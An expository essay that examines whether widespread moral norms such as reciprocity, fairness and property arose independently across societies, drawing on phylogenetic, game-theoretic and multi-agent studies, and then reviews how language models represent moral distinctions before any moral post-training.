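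If a trait fits the tree badly, societies did not faithfully inherit it, but they may have borrowed it from one another rather than invented it independently. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* reports that belief in high gods fitted the tree as badly as any trait studied, and describes such gods as emerging independently. But it also cites an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa in which high gods tracked neither language nor ecology, which suggested that the belief changed rapidly and often spread by borrowing.

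With suitable data, researchers can still conclude that a custom had several origins. *Global phylogenetic analysis reveals multiple origins and correlates of genital mutilation/cutting* (2022) used two worldwide samples and found that both male and female cutting originated multiple times, in some cases 5,000 to 7,000 years ago. Female cutting arose almost only in societies that already practised male cutting.

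Of the survey's seven norms, property has received the most relevant work, in studies of land ownership. *The sequential evolution of land tenure norms* (Kushnick, Gray and Jordan, 2014) classified 97 Austronesian societies by whether individuals, kin groups, larger groups or nobody owned land. Common descent explained the pattern better than borrowing did. *The Evolution and Ecology of Land Ownership* (Haynie, Kushnick and colleagues) examined 73 Bantu-speaking societies in Africa, using the earliest recorded norms to avoid colonial influence. But in these societies, only ownership by kin groups showed even a moderate tendency to follow ancestry, and a society was more likely to have some form of land ownership if its neighbours did.

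In both language families, the best-fitting model had societies moving back and forth along the same sequence, from no land ownership to individual, then group, then kin-group ownership. This hints that land rules develop along similar lines in unrelated societies, although two other models fitted the Bantu data almost as well. Neither study counted how often people came to think theft was wrong, which they may believe even where nobody owns land.

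The closest study to reciprocity is by Ringen and colleagues, who examined whether typical households shared food with other households daily or almost daily. About a third of societies in the source data had this custom. It was more common where households also shared labour, and less common where people stored food, kept livestock or traded food with outsiders, which are other ways to protect against a bad day's hunting. Ancestry explained little of the variation. Ringen and colleagues conclude that sharing norms "reliably emerge as part of cooperative economies".

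The study estimated how closely food sharing followed ancestry and did not count origins, so this result suggests repeated origin but does not establish it. The study also could not cleanly separate societies that inherited sharing from those that borrowed it, because related societies tend to live near each other (ancestral and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.88). The coders recorded whether households shared food, not whether people thought it wrong to refuse.

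There is even less evidence about norms against harm. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, searched ethnographic documents from 131 societies, one per society, for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaches of rules about religion and food. Ancestry accounted for between 4% and 17% of the variation in whether a document mentioned each type of punishment, such as fines or execution. They infer that punishment systems change fairly quickly. Patchy records could produce the same result, since random gaps would make related societies look less alike than they are. Only 17% of the documents contained evidence of rules against rape, more plausibly because the documents are incomplete than because the other societies lacked such rules.

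No published study appears to have counted how many times norms about reciprocity, harm or fairness arose independently. *State formation across cultures* matched 868 societies to a world family tree to study the origins of states, so the lack of such a tree is no longer the main obstacle. Someone would still have to record the norms for enough societies, and distinguish societies that lack a norm from those where the ethnographer didn't mention it.

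The most widespread norms would remain the hardest to study. If almost every society has a norm, the tree can't show whether it arose once long ago or many times recently, because both histories fit the data about equally well. Researchers also couldn't easily check the answer against archaeology, since a norm such as a duty to return favours leaves no physical remains. Political organisation can leave such evidence. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* praises a study of political complexity in the Pacific for comparing its reconstructions with other evidence. The study inferred that an ancestral people had lived in small independent communities, and archaeologists had found only small settlements.

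### Invented many times, or evolved once?

Even a perfect count of cultural origins would not settle the role of biology. A norm might rest on an evolved disposition that all humans share, much like the ability to grow calluses where a tool rubs the hand, which no society had to invent. The norm would then have a single biological origin, even if it appeared only in some societies because their circumstances differed. Ringen and colleagues accept that worldwide comparisons like theirs can be read either way. Such comparisons can test for convergent evolution, in which societies separately develop the same norm, or for what they call "context-dependent human universals".

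Morality-as-cooperation allows for both, since it covers instincts as well as institutions. Paul Bloom complained in his comment on the survey that it never says which parts are innate and which are learned. The reply argues that if morality is at least partly innate, people should have several separate moral adaptations, and each of the seven kinds of morality should be moderately heritable and have its own basis in the brain. It contrasts this with the view that humans have one general capacity for acquiring norms and learn all the content. On that view, shared biology explains why every society has norms but not why so many have the same ones.

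Evidence from other animals gives some support to the idea of old, shared dispositions. Curry and colleagues cite research showing that many species respect prior possession and that some primates react badly to unequal treatment. *Social interdependencies* goes further, arguing that morality began in the care of offspring and later extended to other members of close-knit groups, in humans and many other species. If this is right, the 47 societies in which the survey found helping kin did not each have to invent it. But an animal that leaves another's territory alone may only be avoiding a fight. Bloom points out that rats and dogs presumably cooperate without any notion of right and wrong, so the behaviour may come from biology and become a norm only through culture.

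Whether these norms arose independently affects what their recurrence can predict about a learner without human biology. If humans evolved to resent losing their possessions, and people everywhere condemn a man who keeps a borrowed drill for that reason, the norm's recurrence is evidence about human emotions. It would give no reason to expect the same norm in artificial agents that had never met a human, unless their situation happened to reward it. If many societies instead worked out the rule separately because lending breaks down without it, agents that lend to each other might work it out too.

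A language model has no evolved resentment, but it learns from text written by people who have it. It could therefore learn a widespread norm without ethics data even if the norm had evolved only once. So if recurring norms do predict what models learn, that would not show that the norms had many origins.

### The observers are not independent either

The ethnographers were not fully independent of one another either. Many trained in the same traditions, read the same books and wrote in the same few European languages. Requiring professional training improved the quality of the survey's reports, but it probably also made them more alike.

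One example is the Kapauku of New Guinea, whose idea of justice is "uta-uta", or half-half. Their ethnographer wrote that it "comes very close to what we call equity". He may well have been right, but the comparison was his own. Another ethnographer, Fried, suggested that one could discuss marriage among the Tarahumara of Mexico "in terms of the property concept", with adultery as a kind of theft. But the Tarahumara themselves used the word "robbery", so the category wasn't only his.

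The archive's indexers also added categories of their own. They filed passages under "Ethics" using a definition that lists loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, and cowardice and the neglect of kin as examples of breaches. Several of the survey's seven norms were therefore in the indexers' definition before anyone tested the theory. This overlap can't explain all the results, because the definition doesn't mention property, the most widespread norm, and the researchers also ran keyword searches across the whole archive.

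Researchers can measure some of these effects. Garfield and colleagues found that longer documents were more likely to mention every type of punishment. The 21 documents, out of 131, with a female author or co-author differed from the rest in how often they mentioned fines and other material penalties. The year of publication made no detectable difference. Ringen and colleagues adjusted for the period each ethnographer described, in case ethnographers' interests had changed over time.

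Such adjustments work only where observers differ. A habit shared by the whole profession, such as reading a moral duty into any regular exchange of gifts, would bias all 60 records in the same direction, and adding more societies would not correct it. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by questioning people directly, as Barrett and colleagues did in their study of battery and theft, although they still had to choose which stories to tell.

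## Why would the same norms arise more than once?

If unrelated societies arrived at the same norms separately, the most likely reason is that they repeatedly faced the same problems. For example, anyone who lends a tool risks not getting it back, whatever their language or ancestry.

Morality-as-cooperation is a theory built on this idea. Curry and colleagues distinguish zero-sum situations, in which one person's gain is another's loss, from situations in which everyone can gain. Shared gains are hard to secure because people may cheat, misunderstand one another or fight. According to the theory, natural selection gave humans instincts that solve some of these problems, and people invented rules to solve others.

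### Seven norms and the problems behind them

| Problem | Solution | What people come to call good |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, but helping them is costly | Help when the relative gains enough | Helping kin |
| People gain by acting together, but must settle on how | Traditions, leaders, badges of membership | Loyalty to the group |
| A partner can take a benefit and give nothing back | Cooperate only with those who cooperate | Returning favours, revenge, making amends |
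| A fight would hurt both rivals | Display strength instead of fighting | Bravery |
| A fight would hurt both rivals | Give way to the stronger | Deference |
| Two people claim something they could split | Divide it according to bargaining power | Fairness |
| Two people claim the same thing | Leave it with whoever had it first | Respect for property |

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when helping kin can evolve. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is how much the relative gains, and c is how much the helper loses. For full sisters r is 0.5, so one sister must gain more than twice what the other loses.

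Respect for possession holds up without police as long as losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. Suppose a drill is worth 4 to whoever ends up with it, and losing a fight is worth −6. Two people who always fight each win half the time, so they average (4 − 6)/2 = −1. If everyone defends what they hold and gives way over what others hold, nobody fights, and a person who is the holder half the time averages 2. A bully who always fights does worse there. He gets 4 when he is the holder, because the others give way, and averages −1 when he isn't, so his overall average is 1.5.

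According to the theory, how much people value a norm depends on how often they face the problem it addresses. Curry and colleagues suggest that fairness was rare in their survey partly because people in the sampled societies may have dealt more with relatives, neighbours and superiors than with mobile strangers of equal standing. They call this a conjecture, and the coders' disagreement over what counted as fairness explains the rarity at least as well.

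Problems of cooperation can also conflict with each other. *Morality as cooperation*, Curry's 2016 account of the theory, describes someone about to leave to defend their country when their mother phones to say she is seriously ill. In such cases, the theory predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That prediction is hard to test without a way to measure which cooperation is larger.

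### Why it can pay to return a favour

Suppose two neighbours swap tools, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Yet if both cheat, both end up worse off than if both had been honest. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

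Imitation makes the problem worse by spreading cheating. In a standard model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains, people occasionally compare their payoff with a random person's, and they are more likely to copy that person the better he or she did. Each round of copying multiplies a strategy's share of the population by its payoff divided by the average payoff. If half the people are honest and pairs form at random, honest people average 1.5 and cheats average 3. The honest share falls from 50% to 33% in one round, then to 18%, and keeps falling.

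Skyrms (2007) concludes that any account of how cooperation evolves has to change either the game or the way people meet. In a large population with random pairing, cheats and cooperators meet the same mix of partners, so cheats must do better on average.

Repetition changes the game. Suppose that the neighbours expect to deal with each other again, and let w be the weight each gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for the chance that there will be a next round, and it is lower if the player is impatient. Suppose also that each neighbour is honest until the other cheats and then cheats forever. Staying honest brings 3 in every round:

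3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Honesty pays at least as well when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains today, and the bottom is the difference in payoff between exploiting an honest partner and being stuck with another cheat. If w is simply the chance of meeting again, 0.5 means the two will deal with each other twice on average, counting today. Neighbours easily meet that threshold, but two strangers at a market may not.

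Under permanent retaliation, one misunderstanding would ruin the arrangement for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, allows a cheat to make amends. But it also lets the cheat alternate between cheating and honesty, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, deterring that requires a weight of at least two thirds. A forgiving norm of reciprocity therefore needs a more lasting relationship than a vengeful one.

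The argument also requires that nobody knows which round is the last. If both neighbours knew, they would cheat in the last round, so they would have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real people don't reliably reason this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds.

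The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the neighbours will become honest. If one always cheats, the other's best reply is to cheat too, however often they meet. Repetition explains how a norm of returning favours could last once people have it, but not how they came to have it.

### Why people might split things equally

Two people find a cake, and neither has a better claim to it. Each writes down the share they demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that when people play this game for money in experiments, they split equally. Rational self-interest doesn't explain the equal split, because unequal splits can also be in both players' interest. If you expect me to demand 90%, your best demand is 10%, and my best demand is then 90%.

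Skyrms simulated populations in which people demanded shares of a cake and copied successful strategies. The simulations began with random mixtures of demands, and about 62% of the starting populations ended with everyone demanding half. Alexander and Skyrms ran 100,000 trials with ten dimes instead of a cake. Everyone came to demand five dimes in 62,209 trials. In 27,469, the population split into people who demanded four and people who demanded six, and nearly all the rest ended in a wider split, such as three and seven. Across versions with coarser or finer divisions, between 57% and 63% of starting populations ended in equal division.

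Unequal splits survive because a newcomer who demands an equal share earns less than everyone else. Suppose two thirds of people demand four of ten dimes and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get it. Those who demand six get it only when they meet someone who demands four, so they average 6 × 2/3 = 4. A newcomer who demands five also succeeds only with people who demand four and averages 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.33, so nobody copies them.

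A population could escape this trap if people occasionally experimented with different demands, because those who demand five do better once they and the modest players together make up more than 80% of the population. In a population of 10,000, however, 1,334 greedy people would have to change their demand at the same moment. Alexander and Skyrms called this "an explanation that lives at infinity" and were dissatisfied with it.

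Their own solution was to have people bargain with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each player bargained with the eight around them and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 rounds on average. In the few failures, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had started out demanding half. When the researchers drew each player's eight partners at random instead, the success rate fell back to 68%, so the higher rate came from the neighbourhoods rather than the copying rule. A patch of fair players grows at its edge, where a greedy player earns at most 30 dimes because he gets nothing from the three of his eight neighbours who demand five. The fair players facing him earn 35, and those one row back earn 40.

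The same effect appears whenever people tend to meet others like themselves. Even a small extra chance of meeting their own kind (a correlation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1) makes equal division almost certain. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's basic results with a different model but doubted that players would tend to meet their own kind, because greedy players get nothing from one another and so have good reason to look for modest partners instead. They also had "substantial doubts" that a habit of demanding half amounts to a concept of justice.

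The model explains an even split between people in identical positions, but in most real divisions people's positions differ because, for example, one person caught the fish, owns the boat, or is the chief's nephew. It is therefore unsurprising that average offers in the ultimatum game, where the two players have different roles, ranged so widely across small-scale societies.

### How norms spread within and between groups

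Copying successful people can spread fairness, but in the one-off prisoner's dilemma it spreads cheating. Interacting mainly with neighbors protects cooperation only sometimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the dilemma played on a grid, where the payoff for mutual cooperation is 1.1. Cheats take over within six rounds if the payoff for cheating a cooperator is 2.8, but patches of cooperators survive if it is 1.2. Something else has to sustain cooperation when the temptation to cheat is large, and many researchers think it is punishment.

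Punishing people who break a norm helps the whole group but puts the punisher at risk. Someone who confronts a thief, for example, may get hurt while making the street safer for everyone. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can therefore exploit those who punish. The group could also punish people who don't punish, but then someone would have to punish anyone who failed to do that.

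Their solution relies on each further level of punishment being needed less often. Suppose that people cheat 5% of the time and that a punisher loses 1 each time they punish. Someone who always punishes cheats then loses an average of 0.05 per encounter. People can fail to punish only when someone has cheated, so if 5% of punishments also fail to happen, someone who punishes those failures loses an average of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At some level the loss is so small that a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Once most people punish at that level, people do better by punishing at the level below than by shirking, and so on down the levels until they do better by cooperating than by cheating. The argument starts from a group in which most people already cooperate and punish, so it explains how a norm persists better than how it begins.

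Herbert Gintis, another commentator on Curry and colleagues' paper, also suggests why punishment might have become easier and less risky for humans in particular. Once people had weapons for hunting, anyone could kill anyone else, for example while the victim slept. Physical strength no longer protected a bully from the group, and leaders had to persuade people.

Competition between groups could then favour some norms over others. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, apply the idea of group selection to culture. Genetic differences between neighbouring groups fade quickly when people intermarry, but newcomers usually adopt local customs, so cultural differences can last long enough for selection between groups to act on them. A group whose members trust each other may win wars or attract migrants, or its neighbours may copy it.

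Norms that recur across societies may not have arisen independently. A group that conquers its neighbours, or that they imitate, passes on its norms, so a useful rule could become nearly universal after being invented only once. Competition between groups can also spread norms that mainly serve the strong, since a conqueror can impose rules that nobody would have copied voluntarily.

### The partner-choice account

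In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber offer a rival explanation in which people choose whom to work with and leave out anyone with a reputation for taking too much. This explanation doesn't require anyone to punish others.

Suppose two people can make 10 together, and either could get 5 by working with somebody else. If one demands 6, the other would get only 4 and would do better elsewhere. Because their alternatives are equal, they split the 10 evenly. If one works three times as hard, other partners will offer that person more too, so the stable division moves towards what each contributes. On this view, a sense of fairness is an adaptation for being a partner whom others keep choosing.

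*The moral consequences of social selection* extends an earlier version of the idea, which it credits to Richard Alexander. If people prefer generous partners in marriage and foraging, generous people will often end up together, and such pairs will do better than selfish ones. This gives a reason why people would tend to meet others like themselves, which made equal division so likely in Skyrms's model. It also answers part of the objection from D'Arms and colleagues, because modest people can refuse the greedy people who may want them as partners. The paper also combines partner choice with group sanctions against bullies, thieves and cheats, so the two accounts can be compatible.

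Partner choice can explain norms only among people who can leave a relationship. It explains little about what a master owes a slave, or why people obey elders they didn't choose. It may better explain proportional sharing among equals, while punishment better explains duties to a group that people can't easily leave. The finding that people made more generous offers in societies with more market trade fits both explanations, because trade gives people more alternative partners and more practice with rules for dealing with strangers.

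### Could the same mechanisms support any norm at all?

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) contains the most serious objection to explaining norms in this way. Boyd and Richerson modelled people who follow a rule, punish those who break it and punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, nobody gains by departing from the rule, whether or not the rule benefits the group. A society could enforce a duty to wear a painful hat as firmly as a duty to share meat. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, similarly finds that norms can persist even when they leave the individual and the group worse off.

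Repeated games have the same weakness. According to the folk theorem, roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern that gives each of them more than they could secure on their own. In the tool-swapping game, each neighbour can guarantee himself 1 per round by cheating. Suppose both neighbours are honest for two rounds, and in every third round the same neighbour may cheat the other without retaliation. The cheater averages 3.67 per round and the other averages 2. Both averages exceed 1, so the threat of permanent retaliation for any other cheating can sustain this unequal arrangement. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of Eric Rasmusen's game theory textbook, accordingly doesn't accept endless repetition as a satisfactory explanation of cooperation. The possession calculation also works in reverse. A rule that the newcomer always gets the drill would prevent fights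 equally well, although the drill would keep changing hands.

A defender of morality-as-cooperation can accept all this and still explain why norms recur. If punishment can stabilise almost any rule, isolated societies should end up enforcing very different ones, and in dress, food and ritual they do. The rules that recur therefore need a further explanation, and the benefits of cooperation are a good candidate. Competition between groups adds some pressure against harmful norms, though perhaps not enough to remove them all. But this defence is incomplete, because shared emotions, such as disgust at corpses, could also lead isolated societies to the same rules, whether or not those rules help anyone cooperate.

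Smith and Kurzban support this point with norms that seem to block cooperation. Many people oppose the sale of kidneys even when buyer and seller would both gain and a patient might otherwise die. People also judge it impermissible to kill one person to save five. They say they would be more willing to kill the one if all six were their siblings than if all six were strangers, yet they judge the two acts equally wrong. Curry and colleagues reply that evolved morals should work as rules of thumb, which misfire in new situations such as organ transplants. This reply is reasonable for kidney sales but less convincing as a general defence, because defending a theory this way requires some independent way to tell a misfire from a counterexample.

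### Cooperation without right and wrong

If rats and dogs can cooperate without moral concepts, as Bloom argues, the need to cooperate can't be enough to produce morality. He asks why humans didn't come to see cooperation as merely nice, the way most people see ice cream.

In their reply, Curry and colleagues point to our sense that moral demands come from outside us. They argue that whether an act promotes cooperation is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and that other people do impose moral demands on us. Someone acting alone can rely on likes and dislikes, but people who want to cooperate need a standard they can all appeal to. They also cite the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that treating morality as external helps to build cooperation.

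This explains why moral concepts would be useful to creatures that argue about what to do. It doesn't explain how those creatures acquired them, or why other cooperative species do without them. Most of the models above don't explain this either, because their players have strategies and payoffs but make no moral judgments. A player following tit-for-tat withholds cooperation from a cheat without thinking the cheat did wrong. These models can at most explain the behaviour that a norm requires, but a moral norm is also a judgment about that behaviour.

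### Agents that learn from reward alone

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on artificial agents that have read no human text. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives points and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more points.

Reciprocity does not appear automatically. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues note that self-interested learners often fail to cooperate. Their agents learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas when given a long memory and a training method that accounted for the other agents' learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues had found a similar contrast in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that ignored their partner's learning failed to establish cooperation, while agents that anticipated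 how their own moves would change the partner's later behaviour learned to play tit-for-tat.

The supply of resources also affects what agents learn. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents collect apples in a simulated orchard, where each could temporarily knock the other out with a beam. The agents learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce. These results fit the theory's claim that cooperation depends on the structure of the situation, and count against the simpler idea that intelligent learners will discover reciprocity wherever it would benefit them.

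*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) bears directly on the "anything else" objection. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents forage among berries, one kind of which had a slow-acting poison. The agents learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish offenders. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved their learning further, apparently because it gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. A pointless norm can therefore help support a useful one. However, the researchers chose which berries were taboo, so the agents learned to follow and enforce norms without inventing any.

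Language models have already read about revenge, promises and tit-for-tat, so experiments in which they play these games don't show that the games taught them reciprocity. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that after its partner defected once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected from then on, which is the permanent retaliation in the calculation above. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes let the most successful agents in a giving game pass their strategies to the next generation. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over the generations, while those built on GPT-4o did not. Both played the same game, so the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

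### What this means for a model trained on text

The pressures described above, from retaliation to the loss of a partner, acted on the people who wrote the training text and do not act on a language model in pretraining. The training procedure adjusts the model just as readily towards a story in which a thief prospers as towards one in which he is caught. The model can recover the norms that arose from these pressures only from the traces people left in their writing.

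Text without ethics data still contains indirect traces of moral norms, such as lenders who ask for deposits, borrowers who apologise, and families who take in an orphaned nephew without discussing why. If morality-as-cooperation is right, a model should learn widespread norms from this text more easily than other norms, because ordinary stories show the problems that widespread norms solve. A model that has learned how people react to losses could predict that the owner of an unreturned drill will be angry, and that others will take his side, even if no sentence calls the borrower's conduct wrong. It would have no basis for predicting a taboo on a harmless berry unless the text stated the rule or showed someone suffering for breaking it.

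The size of this advantage depends on how people enforce a norm. Punishment is memorable, and a society that punishes people for eating berries will produce stories about it, so a strictly enforced local norm could leave clearer traces in text than a widespread norm that people follow without comment. Partner choice may leave very few traces. If a man keeps the tools he borrows, his neighbours may stop lending to him, and most of them will never write down why.

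## What do models pick up about morality before anyone trains them to be moral?

A base model is trained only to predict text, so whatever it has learned about morality came from what people wrote. That text includes explicit moral writing, such as sermons and advice columns, as well as indirect traces of norms, such as lenders asking for deposits. Base models can therefore show whether moral learning requires moral post-training, but not whether it requires ethics data, because their training data already includes some.

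### A "moral direction" in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to locate morality inside a language model. They studied BERT, which was trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They turned actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into questions ("Should I lie?") and recorded the list of numbers BERT produced for each one. These numbers work like coordinates, making each action a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers then found the direction along which the points were most spread out. Because bad actions lay towards one end and good ones towards the other, the researchers used a phrase's position along this direction as its moral score.

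The scores correlated with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and from 234 people online, at 0.78 and 0.79 respectively. They also varied with context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Some scores were oddly wrong. For example, eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing, while the online participants put it at 0.8.

The result depended on the choice of verbs. The researchers had picked actions that earlier work classed as good, bad or in between. When they used random verbs, the main direction correlated with people's answers only moderately or not at all. BERT had evidently learned enough from its training text to rank actions much as people do, but finding that ranking required knowing roughly which actions were good and which were bad.

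### Norms in other countries

The people whose answers closely matched BERT's scores all spoke English, and about half of the online participants lived in North America or Europe. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) tested whether models trained mostly on English text also capture the moral views of people elsewhere. Ramezani and Xu gave models sentences such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence ending in "never justifiable", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two endings. They checked these scores against the World Values Survey, in which people from 55 countries had rated 19 topics.

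GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the English speakers' ratings, but at only 0.41 with the country-by-country ratings. The large version of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, reached 0.21 on the country-by-country ratings. OpenAI had already given this version of GPT-3 some post-training, so GPT-2 better shows what pretraining alone provides. Part of the gap between GPT-3's two correlations comes from the topics, because the English speakers had rated acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as killing people, while the survey asks about contested ones, such as divorce. But the models also did better for rich Western countries than for the rest. For the other countries, GPT-3 rated political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable than people there did.

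Ramezani and Xu also checked whether the models had picked up which topics countries disagree about. The medium-sized GPT-2 did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73 between the disagreement in its scores and the disagreement in the survey. GPT-3 showed no significant relationship, and its scores implied more disagreement about stealing than about abortion. Respect for property was the most widespread norm in the survey of 60 societies, so GPT-3 erred on a norm that recurs. A model can condemn theft without capturing how widely societies agree that it is wrong. The prediction requires only that models learn widespread norms better, not that they learn which norms are widespread.

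Training GPT-2 further on the survey answers raised its country-level correlation from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that were not in the training data. Its correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

Newer models still show a gap. According to *One Model, Many Morals*, a 2025 follow-up by the same two researchers covered 75 countries and again found larger limitations outside the West. *One Model, Many Morals* also compared the judgments of 13 models with those people had given in their own languages. Agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the model examined most closely explained its judgments mainly by appealing to consequences in five of the six languages. A model that learned most of its moral reasoning from English text and applied it in every language would produce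 the same pattern, so this uniformity doesn't establish that all cultures share a morality.

### How a probe works

Most recent studies look at a model's activations as well as its answers, and many use probes. Suppose a model's activations for each sentence were just two numbers, 3 and 1 for "He kept the drill" and 1 and 2 for "He oiled the drill". A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and −1, the first sentence gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 − 2 = −1, so calling positive totals "moral" and negative ones "neutral" sorts both correctly. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. A computer finds the weights that best separate a set of example sentences, and the researcher tests them on new sentences. If the probe still works, the activations contained the distinction in a simple form.

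A probe can succeed just by detecting individual words, though. One set of test pairs in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) contrasts sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A program that only counts words, with no language model, can sort these pairs with 86% accuracy, so a probe that does a little better may be detecting only words like "betrayed".

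A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, because the activations may contain a distinction that has no effect on what the model writes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

### Moral concerns in base models

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They found a direction in the models' activations for each of five moral concerns from Moral Foundations Theory. The base models already had these directions, which separated Reddit posts relevant to a concern from comparison posts in all 35 combinations of base model and concern.

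The separation was often weak. In every combination, the direction would rank a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, but chance alone would give 50%. The researchers also reported the result from the best layer of the network for each combination, which makes the separation look stronger.

Post-training strengthened the separation for care in one Llama model and for purity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. This suggests that a chatbot's moral distinctions first appear before post-training.

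The researchers then added each direction to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the concern carried more weight in the answers as they added more of its direction, and less when they subtracted it. These directions therefore affect what a model writes, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Across the base models, the separation was typically strongest for authority and weakest for loyalty. The survey of 60 societies found the reverse order, with helping one's group in 73% of societies and deference in 58%. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the categories don't match exactly and the measure depends on which Reddit posts people labelled. But it suggests that a model need not represent more widespread concerns more clearly, at least when it was trained on a very broad range of text.

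In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared such directions by training a separate probe for each of six concerns (the same five plus liberty) on base models from Ai2. Each probe's weights define a direction, and two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated contrasts, such as past versus present tense or positive versus negative sentiment. The moral directions were therefore distinct but had something in common.

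The similarity among the moral probes may not come from morality. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also emotionally charged, and the study did not compare them with sentences that were charged but not moral. It did show that the method can easily make unrelated probes look similar. In the main comparison, each probe had its own matched set of neutral sentences. When the six unrelated probes all used the same neutral sentences instead, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral probes.

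Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together, will form another. The models' directions showed no sign of this. Six items can form two groups of three in ten ways, and the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth. Care and purity paired most consistently, although the theory puts them in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable, so people may write about them in similar ways. The test was too weak to rule out the predicted grouping, however, because with only ten possible groupings even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

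If the directions reflect which words and situations occur together in text, a norm that people write about vividly could be easier for a model to learn than one that more societies share.

### When moral distinctions appear in pretraining

Researchers can watch these distinctions form because Ai2 publishes checkpoints, which are copies of its models saved at different points in training. In the study of probing accuracy, Reblitz-Richardson used 37 checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 training steps, or roughly every 2 billion tokens. By step 36,000, the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens.

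By step 1,000, a probe could separate pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" with more than 70% accuracy, averaged over all layers. Accuracy had reached about 94% by step 4,000 and improved little after that.

In a second set of pairs, designed to be harder, the main verb stays the same and the context changes the moral verdict. In one pair, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes "to humiliate her younger brother". In another, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. None of the sentences contains an obviously loaded word such as "murder" or "torture". Average accuracy on these pairs passed 70% at about step 5,000, though this ranged from step 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the study split the pairs into training and test sets. The average levelled off at 77%.

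The order alone can't establish that the model learns moral words before moral meaning, because the word-counting program is also less accurate on the harder pairs, at 63%. The study also tested sentiment and grammar, and across all four sets of pairs, the better the word counter did, the earlier the probe passed 70%.

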